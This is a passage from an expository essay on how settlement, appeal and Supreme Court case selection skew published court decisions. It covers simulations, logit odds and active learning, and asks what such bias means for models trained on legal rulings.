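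The selection explanation also fits state courts poorly. Plaintiffs won 58% of the injury and contract trials in Farole and Cohen's data. If trial courts were equally likely to err in each direction, plaintiffs should have done better on appeal than defendants. Yet appeals courts changed the result least often when the trial had produced no award, and plaintiffs brought most of those appeals. It doesn't help much to suppose that losing plaintiffs are more stubborn. If 10% of them appealed with cases as good as the defendants' and another 2% appealed with no hope, their success rate would fall from 41.5% to about 35%, not to 21.5%. Selection probably explains part of the federal gap, but given the state figures, judges' attitudes or differences in what each side argues may also play a part.

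Whatever the cause, about 60% of the federal appeals in the table either left a defendant's victory in place or overturned a plaintiff's. Appeals opinions therefore lean towards defendants, as trial judges' published rulings tend to. Researchers can't correct for this by reusing an estimate of which cases go to trial. Heise and Wells's *Revisiting Eisenberg and Plaintiff Success* found no statistically significant association in state courts between plaintiffs' success at trial and their success in keeping a victory on appeal. It concludes that going to trial and defending an appeal are separate decisions.

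### Law without much evidence

An appeals court considers only the arguments the parties present, and those arguments have to identify a mistake. *Civil Trials on Appeal* (Waters and Sohni, 2007) examines which kinds of alleged trial error are associated with reversals. According to Edwards and Elliott, appeals courts mainly decide questions of law, and defendants in particular rarely challenge findings of fact.

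Suppose the dismissed warehouse worker wins before a jury. The jurors heard her supervisor testify about falling orders, did not believe him, and gave no reasons. The employer has little hope of persuading an appeals court that the jurors should have believed him, so it will argue instead that the judge misstated the legal test or should not have let a colleague testify. The appeals court's opinion may then contain ten pages on the judge's instructions and one paragraph on the evidence. Readers will learn what a judge must tell a jury in an age discrimination case, but not what made the supervisor unconvincing or how workers without an incriminating email usually prove their claims.

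Deference also means that an appeals court can affirm a judgment, or leave it in place, without deciding whether it would have reached the same result. If two shops each left a spill on the floor for twenty minutes, and one jury found its shop liable while another did not, an appeals court could affirm both verdicts because a reasonable jury could have gone either way. A model that took each ruling as the appeals court's own view of the conduct would find a contradiction, although the court never decided whether twenty minutes was too long.

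### How the Supreme Court chooses its cases

In most US states, an intermediate court has to hear any appeal that reaches it, while the highest court can choose. The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all of its cases from petitions by losing parties. In the term that began in October 2003, it gave full opinions in 83 of 7,781 cases, or 1.1%, according to Schauer, in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*

Supreme Court Report's *Questions presented*, an unofficial docket count, lists 4,134 petitions for the latest complete term, which began in October 2025. About two thirds came from people who could not afford the court fees. The same website's page on the Justices, *October Term 2025*, lists 57 argued cases that the Court decided by written opinion, about 1.4% of the number of petitions. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*, puts the number of cases heard at 59. The percentage is approximate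 because the Court often hears a case in the term after it receives the petition. It is higher than in 2003 only because petitions have fallen faster than opinions.

Kastellec and Lax (2008) note in *Case Selection and the Study of Judicial Politics* that the Justices prefer hard, important or controversial cases to routine ones. The Justices may also want to correct a mistake or resolve a disagreement between appeals courts. By then, the parties have already chosen twice not to settle, once before the trial court's decision and once before the appeals court's. Kastellec and Lax warn that each step introduces a different bias and that the biases may compound. They use simulations to measure the effect on estimates of how much weight courts give each fact.

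Reversal rates can be a misleading measure of how willing judges are to overrule another court. Kastellec and Lax cite figures showing that, over the twentieth century, federal appeals courts reversed in about 30% of their published decisions, while the Supreme Court reversed about 60% of the time. They think the gap probably exists because the Justices pick cases in order to reverse them, while appeals judges often have to hear routine ones.

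Suppose losing parties ask the Justices to review 4,000 decisions, 400 of which the Justices would consider wrong. They take 60 cases: 36 they consider wrong, and 24 they consider right but that raise a question they want to settle for the whole country. They reverse 60% of the cases they hear, while an appeals court with the same views that had to hear all 4,000 would reverse 10%. The actual 30% reversal rate for appeals courts also reflects selection, because losing parties choose whether to appeal and the figure omits unpublished opinions.

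The Supreme Court's reversal rate has since risen. Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, reports an average of 71.4% since 2007 and 74.6% in the 2024–25 term, so a program that always predicted reversal would be right in most cases. *After Tense Terms, Hints Of High Court Harmony With Circuits* (Overley, 2026) reports that the Justices found fault with the federal appeals courts less often in the following term. The appeals courts may have made fewer mistakes, or the Justices may have chosen more cases in which they agreed with the court below.

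### Authority and frequency

A higher court's opinion deserves extra weight because it binds lower courts, however unusual the case. If the Supreme Court holds that an employee can claim family leave without naming the statute, a hundred earlier trial rulings to the contrary are no longer good law. A model that counted every opinion equally would get the rule wrong.

An opinion is authoritative only on the questions the court answers, though, and the Justices select questions as well as cases. In October 2026 they agreed to hear *Rhoney v. Barbosa da Cunha*, about whether the government can deny bond hearings to immigrants who were never lawfully admitted. As Vladeck (2026) explains in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, they took up what the statute means but not whether denying the hearings would violate the Constitution. If the opinion does not discuss the constitutional question, a learner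 should not infer that the Court considers the denials constitutional.

Some rulings come with little or no reasoning to learn from. Vladeck counts 133 rulings by the full Court on emergency applications in the October 2025 term, more than twice the number of argued cases it decided by written opinion. The Court did not explain at least one important order, about deporting people to countries other than their own.

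A binding rule is also weak evidence of how often people follow it or how they apply it day to day. Suppose a state's highest court holds that shops must clean up spills within a reasonable time, in a case about a bottle that broke during a power cut. Every shop in the state has to obey. Most managers will never read the opinion, but they may tell staff to check the aisles every half hour, and an insurer may pay any customer who fell during a gap in the cleaning log. An AI system advising a shop would need the opinion to judge whether half-hourly checks were enough, but the insurer's files would be more useful for predicting whether an injured customer would be paid.

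## Simulations that try to recover a known rule

Someone who infers a rule from real court decisions cannot check it against the court's true rule, because that rule is unknown. In a simulation, researchers make up the rule, apply it to a large set of cases, and fit a statistical model to only some of the results. They can then compare the estimated rule with the one they made up. Kastellec and Lax used this method to test how badly the Supreme Court's choice of cases might mislead people who study its decisions on police searches.

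### A made-up rule for police searches

The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and if a court finds a search unreasonable, prosecutors usually can't use what the police found. Kastellec and Lax call a decision that approves a search "conservative" and one that rejects it "liberal". They started with a random sample of 1,261 published search decisions by federal appeals courts from 1960 to 1990. Each case included facts such as whether the police searched a home and whether they had a warrant. They made ten copies of the sample, 12,610 cases in all, so that drawing a few hundred cases would use up only a small part of the total.

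They then replaced the real outcomes with ones that followed their own "true" rule, a logit model that gives each fact a weight. Most of the weights came from an analysis of the Supreme Court's search decisions from 1962 to 1998. A case starts with 1.97 points. The search of a home subtracts 2.77, a warrant adds 1.73, and a search that accompanies an arrest adds 2.89. The formula 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the total, x, into the probability that the Court approves the search. If the police search a home without a warrant and no other listed fact applies, the total is −0.80 and the chance of approval is 31%. A warrant raises the total to 0.93 and the chance to 72%.

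A computer decided each case at random, using the probability of approval that the rule gave. About 72 of every 100 home searches with a 72% chance of approval therefore won approval. The randomness stands for everything that affects a real decision but isn't on the list of facts. Overall, the Court approved about 75% of the searches.

In each run, Kastellec and Lax drew 300 cases, fitted a logit model to them, and used the estimated weights to predict the outcomes of all the other cases. They did this 1,000 times for each way of choosing cases. In one version, all 300 cases were a random sample. In the others, about 180 were random and about 120 followed a selection strategy:

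- Close cases had a chance of approval between 45% and 55%.
- Anomalous cases had facts that pointed clearly one way and an outcome that went the other way. The Court rejected a search that had at least an 87% chance of approval, or approved one with a chance of 36% or less.
- Some strategies took only the close or anomalous cases with one of the two outcomes.
- A final strategy took approved home searches to which no exception to the warrant requirement applied.

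The large random share made the selection effects smaller than in a fully selected sample. Kastellec and Lax included it partly so that any harm they found would be harder to dismiss, and partly because a court rarely chooses all of its cases for the same reason.

### What the model got wrong

The model misclassified about 19% of the unseen cases when trained on a random sample and 18% when the sample included extra close cases. The error rate was about 30% with extra anomalous cases, and 53% when all the anomalous cases were rejected searches. Always guessing that the Court approved the search would have been wrong only 25% of the time.

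Much of the 19% error rate was unavoidable because the outcomes were partly random. Even someone who knew the true rule would mispredict one in five of the searches that had an 80% chance of approval. The extra close cases therefore did not measurably worsen the predictions.

The appendix to the paper breaks the errors down by direction. The table gives the results for every 100 unseen cases, of which the Court rejected about 23. (These are means, while the percentages above are medians, so some totals differ by a point.)

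| Cases added to the random ones | Rejections the model caught | Rejections it missed | Approvals it took for rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Close | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Close, rejected | 14 | 8 | 14 |
| Close, approved | 3 | 21 | 1 |
| Anomalous | 1 | 22 | 9 |
| Anomalous, rejected | 16 | 6 | 46 |
| Anomalous, approved | Almost 0 | 23 | Almost 0 |
| Approved home searches without an exception | 5 | 18 | 4 |

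After training on the sample with anomalous approvals, the model was right about 77% of the time because it predicted approval in nearly every case. It would have been useless for learning which searches the Court forbids.

The estimated fact weights were less accurate than the predictions. Under the true rule, searching a home lowers the chance of approval by about 40 percentage points on average. The typical estimate ranged from a reduction of 49 points, when the sample had extra close cases that the Court rejected, to an increase of 3.5 points, when it had extra anomalous cases. An exception to the warrant requirement raises the chance of approval by 16 points under the true rule, but appeared to lower it in the sample with extra anomalous cases. A reader of that sample would think that homes had no special protection and that the recognised exceptions counted against the police.

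Small samples made some real effects hard to detect even without selection. In the random samples, the model nearly always detected the effect of a home, a warrant or an exception, but often found no statistically significant effect for other facts that mattered, such as how extensive the search was. With most of the selection strategies, the model detected the effect of the search's extent in 38% of runs or fewer. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the Court did not care how thoroughly the police searched.

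Adding close cases also raised the share of rejected searches in the sample by about 11 percentage points, from a true share of about 25%. (One sentence in the paper gives the true liberal share as roughly 75%, but that is the conservative share.) Most of this increase comes from the mix of cases. About half of the close cases are rejections, so a sample that is 40% close cases and 60% random cases should contain 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 25% = 35% rejections. If the 40% were all rejections instead, the share would be 55%. A sample made up only of close cases would contain about 50% rejections, however rarely the Court rejected searches in general.

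### Consequences for earlier studies

Kastellec and Lax applied their results to a 2003 study by Klein and Hume of how often lower courts disobey the Supreme Court. Klein and Hume estimated the Court's fact weights from its own decisions, used them to predict how it would decide each lower-court case, and counted every lower-court decision that differed from the prediction as disobedience. They found disobedience in 21% of cases. In the simulation, this method would count at least 18% of cases as disobedience even if every lower court obeyed perfectly.

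In 42% of the supposedly disobedient decisions, liberal judges had approved a search or conservative judges had rejected one. These judges would have been defying the Supreme Court to reach a result they presumably disliked. Errors in the estimated weights are a more likely explanation, although Kastellec and Lax could not show that selection caused all of those errors.

Selection can also make it seem that the law has changed. If the Court starts to choose different cases, the estimated weights of facts can change while the judges' views of those facts stay the same. Some researchers compare these weights before and after a landmark decision and attribute the difference to the decision, when it may come from the change in cases. Vladeck complains that most public and academic analyses of the Court still ignore selection effects.

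The simulation covers only one field of law. The researcher fits a logit model to outcomes that a logit model produced, so the model always has the right form, which may not be true with real rules. The starting pool consisted of published appeals, which the parties and judges had already filtered in the ways that earlier sections describe, so the results measure only the harm from one more filter. Kastellec and Lax also did not try to estimate which mixture of strategies the real Court uses. The contrast between close and anomalous cases is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

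### Selection on facts and selection on outcomes

The contrast follows from a general result about logit models. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023) derive it in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data* for hospital records, which cover only the people who seek treatment at one hospital. The same algebra applies to court decisions. It uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance of winning means odds of 4.

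Let r be the chance that a case becomes visible if the plaintiff would win it, divided by the chance that it becomes visible if she would lose, for cases with a given set of recorded facts. Then:

odds of winning among visible cases = true odds × r

In a logit model, the fact weights are differences in log odds. If r is the same for every combination of facts, selection adds the same constant to the log odds of every case, and the estimated weights are still correct. Otherwise, at least some of them are wrong.

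The table illustrates this with the 200 dismissed workers from the first section. In half of their cases, the employer had an email about the worker's age. The table compares the original settlement pattern with two others, and its last column divides the odds with an email by the odds without one.

| Cases that settle | Wins with an email | Wins without an email | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
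| None | 80 of 100 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 16 |
| 75% of cases with an email, 5% of the others | 20 of 25 (80%) | 19 of 95 (20%) | 16 |
| 75% of the cases the employer would lose | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 85 (6%) | 16 |
| 75 of the 80 losing cases with an email, 5 of the 20 without | 5 of 25 (20%) | 15 of 95 (16%) | 1.3 |

In the second row, settlement depends only on a recorded fact. The decided cases include far too few emails, but they still show correctly how an email changes a worker's chances. In the third row, settlement depends only on who would win. The chances are wrong for both groups, but the odds ratio is still 16. Medical researchers rely on this result when they study a rare disease by comparing equal numbers of sick and healthy people. In the last row, the original pattern, settlement depends on the outcome and the email together, so r differs between the two groups.

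The result in the third row holds only if the model has the right form. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local Case-Control Sampling*, give an invented example in which oatmeal raises the risk of a disease for people with a family history of it and lowers the risk for everyone else. If a model allows oatmeal only one effect, the estimated effect is harmful when the model is fitted to the whole population but protective when it is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Legal facts often interact too. A warrant, for example, matters a great deal for the search of a home but much less for a search that accompanies a lawful arrest. If a model leaves out such interactions, even a simple shortage of one outcome can distort its weights.

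Selection on facts can also cause problems, because some combinations of facts may never appear. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2020) discusses models that predict whether a defendant will commit a crime if released before trial. Researchers can observe this only for defendants whom judges released. If judges never release people with a certain kind of record, a model has to extrapolate from other defendants, which machine-learning models can do badly. The random cases in Kastellec and Lax's samples largely prevented this problem, but it could arise in real litigation if, for example, every employer with a damaging email settled.

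### When the records leave out a fact

Selecting close cases did little harm in Kastellec and Lax's simulation because the selection used only facts included in the model. For a given set of facts, an approved search was as likely to enter the sample as a rejected one, so r was always 1. Real parties use everything they know, including facts that no opinion mentions, to decide whether to settle.

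An invented example shows the difference this can make. Of 400 dismissed workers, half have an email about their age. Half of those with the email, and half of those without it, have a colleague who will testify that the boss wanted younger staff. A worker with both kinds of evidence has a 90% chance of winning, a worker with one kind has a 50% chance, and a worker with neither has a 10% chance. Courts decide all the close cases, which are those with a 50% chance, and the parties settle or drop 90% of the rest.

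| | Colleague testifies | No colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 9 wins in 10 cases | 50 wins in 100 cases |
| No email | 50 wins in 100 cases | 1 win in 10 cases |

A researcher who knows about both kinds of evidence can recover the rule from this table. An email raises the win rate by 40 percentage points whether or not a colleague testifies. But if the opinions never mention the colleagues, the researcher finds that workers with an email won 59 of 110 cases (54%) and workers without one won 51 of 110 (46%). The email seems to add only 7 points because, among the decided cases, a colleague testified for most of the workers without an email but for only a minority of those with one.

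The error in this example came from the parties litigating only close cases, as Priest and Klein's model predicts, and from the missing testimony, not from anyone choosing cases by their outcome. Kastellec and Lax's result for close cases is therefore the best a reader of real opinions can hope for. How far the reader falls short of it depends on how fully judges describe the facts that made a case close.

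### Why close cases help to find a line

When the facts are complete, close cases can be the most useful. In the shop-floor example, suppose a judge always applies the same time limit. A researcher has records of 1,000 spills, sorted by how long each had been there, and wants to find the limit. She asks the judge about the middle one. If the shop is liable, the limit must be lower, and she can ignore the 500 longer spills. She then asks about the middle of what remains, and so on. About ten answers are enough, and nearly all of them concern spills close to the limit.

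Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* uses the same method to illustrate active learning, in which a learner chooses which examples to get answers for. A learner that needs a million random answers to find a threshold with a given accuracy could find it with about 20 well-chosen ones. Examples near the boundary also matter for support vector machines, a common type of classifier. When a support vector machine can separate two groups completely, its dividing line depends only on the examples nearest to it, so removing the others would not move the line.

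The search works only if the researcher already knows that a longer spill is never better for the shop, and if the judge is consistent. If the judge makes a mistake about the first spill, the other nine questions will all fall in the wrong half of the list. The advantage of choosing cases shrinks when even the best possible line gets some cases wrong. If that line is wrong 10% of the time, the formulas that Dasgupta reviews imply that a learner who chooses cases and wants a very exact answer still needs roughly a tenth as many examples as one who takes them at random.

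A learner can also look for the line in the wrong place. One of Dasgupta's examples, translated into spills, has four groups:

| Time on the floor | Share of spills | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 45% | Not liable |
| 15 to 20 minutes | 5% | Liable |
| 30 to 40 minutes | 5% | Not liable under 35 minutes, liable above |
| Over an hour | 45% | Liable |

The learner has to choose a single limit. Its first few random examples will probably come from the two large groups, so it starts with a limit somewhere between them and queries the nearest spills, those lasting 30 to 40 minutes. It soon settles on 35 minutes and never queries a 15-minute spill. This limit gets 5% of spills wrong, while a limit of 12 minutes would get only 2.5% wrong. More queries don't help, because they all concern the same group. Lawyers could make a similar mistake if they kept litigating cases near a limit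 set by an early case, while everyone assumed that shorter spills were safe.

Narrow exceptions are also hard to find. Dasgupta's *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* shows that if a rule gives an unusual answer only in an interval containing one case in 1,000, a learner may need on the order of 1,000 answers to find it, however cleverly it chooses which cases to ask about. Litigation may reveal such exceptions sooner, because a person who falls within one has a good reason to tell the court.

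### Cases that fail on one condition

Legal rules often have several conditions, and a case can be borderline on one and clear on the others. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, tested which cases best help a neural network learn such a rule. They repeated a 1993 experiment by Bench-Capon, which used a fictional benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. An applicant must meet six conditions. One is having reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men. Another is living less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is staying there, and at least 50 miles away otherwise.

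Half of the training examples were eligible applicants. In one training set, the rejected applicants usually failed several conditions (about four on average in Bench-Capon's original data), while in the other each failed exactly one. Steging and colleagues then tested the networks on both kinds of applicant, and on special sets in which only the age condition or only the distance condition determined eligibility. The table gives the accuracy of their simplest network.

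| Training examples | Clear failures | Near misses | Age only | Distance only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 with clear failures | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 with near misses | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 with clear failures | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 with near misses | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The first network scored 99% on applicants like those it had trained on, but did no better than chance on two of the six conditions. It could score well without learning them, because an applicant of the wrong age had usually failed another condition as well. Increasing the number of examples of the same kind twentyfold helped less than training on 2,400 near misses. The networks trained on near misses also handled clear failures well, so the lack of clear failures in their training data did little harm.

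This is good evidence that cases near a boundary can teach a rule efficiently, but the setup was favourable. The fictional office never made a mistake, and the near misses covered all six conditions equally. Lawsuits cover the conditions that people dispute, so a network that learns only from lawsuits may never learn an undisputed one, such as the age limit.

Steging and colleagues also tested a real rule, the Dutch law on when someone must pay for damage they cause. The rule depends on ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples decided at least 96% of all possible cases correctly. One condition for payment is that the law can attribute the act to the person who did it. But in test cases where only this condition failed, the most complex network still ordered payment 87.5% of the time. A model can therefore score high on ordinary cases even when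 it has hardly learned one of the conditions.

### Why anomalous cases do more damage

A close case could reasonably have gone either way, so its outcome fits the rule whichever side wins. In an anomalous case, the recorded facts give the wrong answer. If a sample contains too many anomalous cases, the facts will appear to matter less than they do, or even to have the opposite effect.

Fithian and Hastie describe a sampling method that shows why. It keeps each case with a probability equal to the chance of the opposite outcome, so surprising outcomes are kept more often. If 100 searches each have a 90% chance of approval, and the court approves 90 and rejects 10, the method keeps a tenth of the approvals and nine tenths of the rejections, which leaves nine of each. If another 100 searches each have a 20% chance, and the court approves 20 and rejects 80, it keeps four fifths of the approvals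 and one fifth of the rejections, which leaves 16 of each. In the resulting sample, every kind of search has a 50% chance of approval, so no fact about a search appears to affect the outcome.

Kastellec and Lax's strategy was more extreme, because it added only searches whose outcome was the opposite of what their facts predicted. A model trained on those alone would learn the rule backwards, predicting rejection for the searches most likely to be approved and approval for those least likely. The random cases in each sample moved the estimates back in the right direction. For the search of a home, the two effects nearly cancelled out, so the typical estimate was 0.2 when the true weight was −2.77.

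The worst estimates could also look the most precise. For the effect of a warrant, the anomalous samples gave the estimates furthest from the true value and the smallest standard errors, which measure how much an estimate is likely to vary by chance. For searches that accompanied an arrest, a standard statistical test rejected the true weight in every run with anomalous cases or anomalous rejections. This is probably because a logit model gets the most information from cases that look equally likely to go either way, and anomalous cases make the whole sample look like that. More cases of the same kind would only increase the false confidence. Kundu and colleagues describe the same danger in very large sets of medical records, where chance errors almost vanish but the bias remains.

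Fithian and Hastie deliberately oversample surprising cases so that a small sample can still be informative. They know the probability of keeping each case, so they can correct the result exactly. Nobody knows these probabilities for court decisions, and estimating them is a separate problem.

A reader who has mostly close cases therefore needs fuller descriptions of the facts and some reminder of what clear cases look like. More close cases will then help to locate the line. A reader who has mostly anomalous cases needs ordinary ones, or an explanation of what made the anomalous ones unusual. If the Supreme Court would approve most searches but mainly hears cases in which it wants to create an exception, it will reject many searches in its opinions that looked lawful on the usual facts. A model that learned the weights from those outcomes would predict far more rejections than the Court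 would make across all searches, unless the model also learned from the opinions why the Court made each exception.

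## Whether judges make rules from unrepresentative cases

Even if the databases contained every decision, they would still hold rules that judges made while looking at particular disputes. In common-law systems such as those of the United States and England, a court's reason for deciding one dispute becomes a rule for later ones. If judges see an unusual set of disputes, they may choose different rules than they would if they saw all the conduct the rules govern.

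A skewed rule is a different problem from a skewed sample. If judges make a rule from unrepresentative cases and a learner recovers it correctly, the learner has the law right, because the rule binds people however it came about. But the learner would be mistaken to treat the rule as a considered view of how people should behave in ordinary situations. Legal alignment is vulnerable to this mistake because part of its appeal is that courts have tested their rules in real disputes.

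### What courts cannot see under existing rules

Gillian Hadfield's *Bias in the Evolution of Legal Rules* (1992) argues, as Rubin summarises it in a survey of law and economics, that judges see only a biased sample of potential cases, and that the sample depends on the rules already in force. On this argument, judges cannot move the law towards efficiency even if they want to and even if they make no mistakes. An efficient rule is, roughly, one that keeps the total cost of accidents, precautions and lawsuits as low as possible.

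In *The Trouble with Cases*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2010) draw on Hadfield to explain which people affected by a rule are missing from the cases judges see. Any rule leads some people to comply and others to give up the activity, and neither group normally ends up in court. Judges hear from people who broke the rule or whose conduct was unclear, though many clear violators settle.

Suppose a rule requires every hotel with a pool to employ a lifeguard. Of 1,000 such hotels, 800 hire one for $20,000 a year and 150 close their pools. The other 50 are in remote places where a lifeguard would cost $60,000, and they keep their pools open without one. When a guest drowns, the lawsuit will probably concern one of these 50. A judge who wants to weigh the cost of lifeguards against the lives they save will then hear that a lifeguard costs $60,000, three times what most hotels pay, which may lead her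 to overstate the rule's burden. She will hear nothing from the hotels that closed their pools or the guests who would have liked to swim, which may lead her to understate it. She can't tell from her cases which error is larger. If she relaxed the rule, different hotels would end up in court, and that sample would also be unrepresentative.

A lawyer could call an economist to describe the other 950 hotels. Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that this happens often enough, because the parties seldom gain from discussing other people's cases, outsiders who file briefs select facts that suit their side, and appeals courts have no staff to investigate. Even so, "cannot" seems too strong. A judge with a biased sample may be unable to find the best rule but still recognise a terrible one, such as a lifeguard requirement for ornamental fountains. Hadfield's argument is theoretical, and determining how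 much the missing cases matter would take empirical evidence.

### Why the case at hand looks typical

Schauer adds a psychological reason to distrust rules made from cases. He argues that a judge tends to assume the case in front of her is typical of all those her rule will cover, simply because it is in front of her. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic. People judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so someone whose neighbour has had trouble with a Volvo will overestimate how often Volvos break down.

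Schauer thinks two other biases make this worse. One is anchoring, in which people start from the first example and adjust too little, even when warned. The other is issue framing, in which the striking features of the first case determine what the judge looks for in others. The judge also has to decide the case before her, which narrows her attention and tempts her to adopt whatever rule gives these two parties the right result.

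These biases would be a problem even if courts drew their cases at random, since one case is a very small sample. The parties' choices make the case more likely to be unusual. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a cigarette manufacturer that settles two dozen claims, accepts the verdict in a dozen more, and appeals the one in which the smoker ignored especially obvious warnings. A lawyer for smokers would appeal on behalf of a careful and sympathetic client whose case never reached a jury. Either way, the court makes a rule for all smokers while considering one whom a lawyer chose for being unusual.

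Schauer's main illustration is *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). A city commissioner in Alabama sued the newspaper over an advertisement by civil rights leaders that contained minor errors about the treatment of demonstrators. A jury awarded him $500,000, though it was doubtful that the advertisement had harmed his reputation. The Supreme Court, which had almost no experience of libel cases, held that a public official must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The same rule applies when a newspaper falsely accuses an official of taking bribes. Schauer and Zeckhauser think the Court would almost certainly have made a different rule if it had started from a more typical case like that.

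Schauer points out that no other country had adopted the rule in the next forty years, though he doesn't claim that the rule is wrong. The lack of adoption is weak evidence that the facts of the case produced the rule, because he also regards American free-speech law as an outlier in general. That legal tradition might have led the Court to a similar rule in an ordinary libel case.

Schauer's other examples follow the same pattern. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), an expert blamed a tyre's failure on its manufacturer, although the tyre was bald and had several bad repairs. The Supreme Court responded with a rule that makes judges screen expert witnesses more strictly, but it had no data on how many experts are that unconvincing. In *People v. Collins* (1968), a California prosecutor relied on the product of several probabilities, with no evidence that any of them was accurate or that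 they were independent. Schauer suggests that this misuse may have led California's highest court, and later other courts, to distrust statistical evidence in general.

Judges sometimes complain that courts make rules from unrepresentative cases. Justice White, dissenting in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), objected that the Supreme Court had struck down a whole class of statutes on the basis of a "somewhat atypical" example. Thomas's *How Atypical, Hard Cases Make Bad Law* criticises three later decisions, including *Twombly*, the ruling on motions to dismiss.

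Schauer calls his collection of cases an "existence theorem". It shows that the distortion can happen, but not how often, and he admits that he may have chosen the examples because they came easily to mind. Each example also depends on a guess about what the same judges would have done with different facts.

The evidence for the psychological claim is firmer. Rachlinski, in *Bottom-Up versus Top-Down Lawmaking*, describes an experiment by Holyoak and Simon in which people decided whether a man was liable for an allegedly defamatory message on an internet bulletin board. The answer depended partly on whether a bulletin board is like a newspaper. Participants who had read good things about the man's character were more inclined to find in his favour, and they also changed their view of the newspaper comparison to match. His character was irrelevant to that comparison, so sympathy in one case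 had changed their view of a general proposition that would apply to many others.

In another experiment that Rachlinski describes, Sunstein and colleagues asked people to set punitive damages. Those who saw only a case of fraud awarded more than those who saw only a case of physical injury from a dangerous product. When people saw both cases together, they awarded more for the injury. Courts normally see one case at a time, so judges may make the same kind of mistake. Neither experiment tested judges who were writing rules that would bind other courts, had briefs from both sides, and had to persuade colleagues.

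### When only the failures reach court

Any precise rule sometimes gives the wrong result. Schauer mentions a US rule against insider trading that applies to people who own more than 10% of a company's shares. It restricts an owner of 10.01% who has no inside information and misses an owner of 9.99% who does. He argues that a rule that is right 99% of the time is usually good, but that a court seeing only the other 1% will think it needs repair.

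As an example with invented numbers, suppose landlords must give 24 hours' notice before they enter a flat. They make 100,000 visits a year, and the rule gives the right result for 99,000 of them. In the other 1,000, the landlord gave slightly less notice for a good reason. Fifty of those 1,000 visits lead to a court decision, compared with ten of the 99,000. Courts therefore decide 60 cases, and the rule gives the wrong result in 50 of them, or 83%.

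Now the court considers replacing the rule with a requirement of "reasonable notice". The new rule would correct four fifths of the old errors, but because it is vague, it would give the wrong result for 2% of the visits that the old rule handled correctly.

| | All visits | Visits that reach court |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100,000 | 60 |
| Wrong under the 24-hour rule | 1,000 | 50 |
| Old errors that "reasonable notice" leaves in place | 200 | 10 |
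| New errors under "reasonable notice" | 1,980 | Fewer than 1 |
| Wrong under "reasonable notice" | 2,180 | About 10 |

The change removes about 80% of the errors in the court's sample but more than doubles the errors among all visits. Schauer doesn't offer data on how often courts make this mistake. The size of the effect depends on how much more likely people are to litigate an error than a correct result.

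He also argues that courts are slow to correct bad rules. Once a court has adopted one, people who would lose under it settle or give up, so courts may never get a case in which to reconsider it. This is hard to reconcile with the previous argument, which requires people to litigate cases that the rule clearly decides against them. The two arguments could apply to different litigants. A landlord with one flat has little reason to pay for an appeal over one visit, whereas a company with 5,000 flats might gain from a new rule on every future visit. Schauer notes that repeat players have this incentive. If they bring most of the challenges, courts will reconsider rules that burden large organisations more often than rules that burden everyone else, regardless of which rules are worse.

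### Easy cases

Published decisions contain least about the clearest norms, because people seldom litigate them. Schauer uses a famous example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Nobody would go to court over whether a lorry may take a short cut across the grass. People might well do so over a ceremonial vehicle, or over a noisy machine that isn't quite a vehicle. After fifty years, the law reports could contain a dozen opinions about parades and strange machines and none about lorries, although keeping out lorries was the purpose of the rule. A model that learned the rule only from the outcomes might conclude that it was mostly exceptions. (Karl Llewellyn, whom Schauer and Zeckhauser quote, compared the place of litigated cases among disputes to that of "homicidal mania, or sleeping sickness" in normal life.)

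Judicial opinions may preserve some of the information that the outcomes leave out. A judge deciding about the ceremonial vehicle may well begin by saying that the rule obviously covers lorries. Such remarks are useful to a learner, but judges make them only about easy cases that help explain a hard one.

Precedent can also make cases easy. In the shop-floor example, decisions about spills of ten and forty minutes left only the times between them in doubt. Schauer and Zeckhauser simulated how quickly a consistent court would remove such doubts. A new case counted as settled if its facts were at least as bad for the defendant as in an earlier case that a defendant lost, or at least as good as in one that a defendant won. The table gives the share of new cases still open to dispute.

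| Number of relevant facts | After 10 decisions | After 100 decisions | After 500 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.9% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 57.5% | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| 3 | 80.4% | 48.8% | 29.7% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

With ten relevant facts, almost every new case is better for the defendant than each earlier one in some respects and worse in others, so precedent alone hardly ever settles it. The simulation exaggerates the uncertainty, because lawyers can often predict a result that no precedent strictly requires. It also draws each case's facts at random, so many of its decisions concern cases that precedent had already settled. If only one fact mattered and courts decided only disputed cases, every decision would fall within the range that precedent had left unsettled, and that range would close much faster.

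Most conduct is clearly lawful or clearly unlawful, even though real disputes usually involve many facts. This suggests that conduct is usually easy to classify because people already agree about it, not because a court has decided a matching case. If so, even a complete set of decisions would leave out most of that agreement.

### Other cases and other courts

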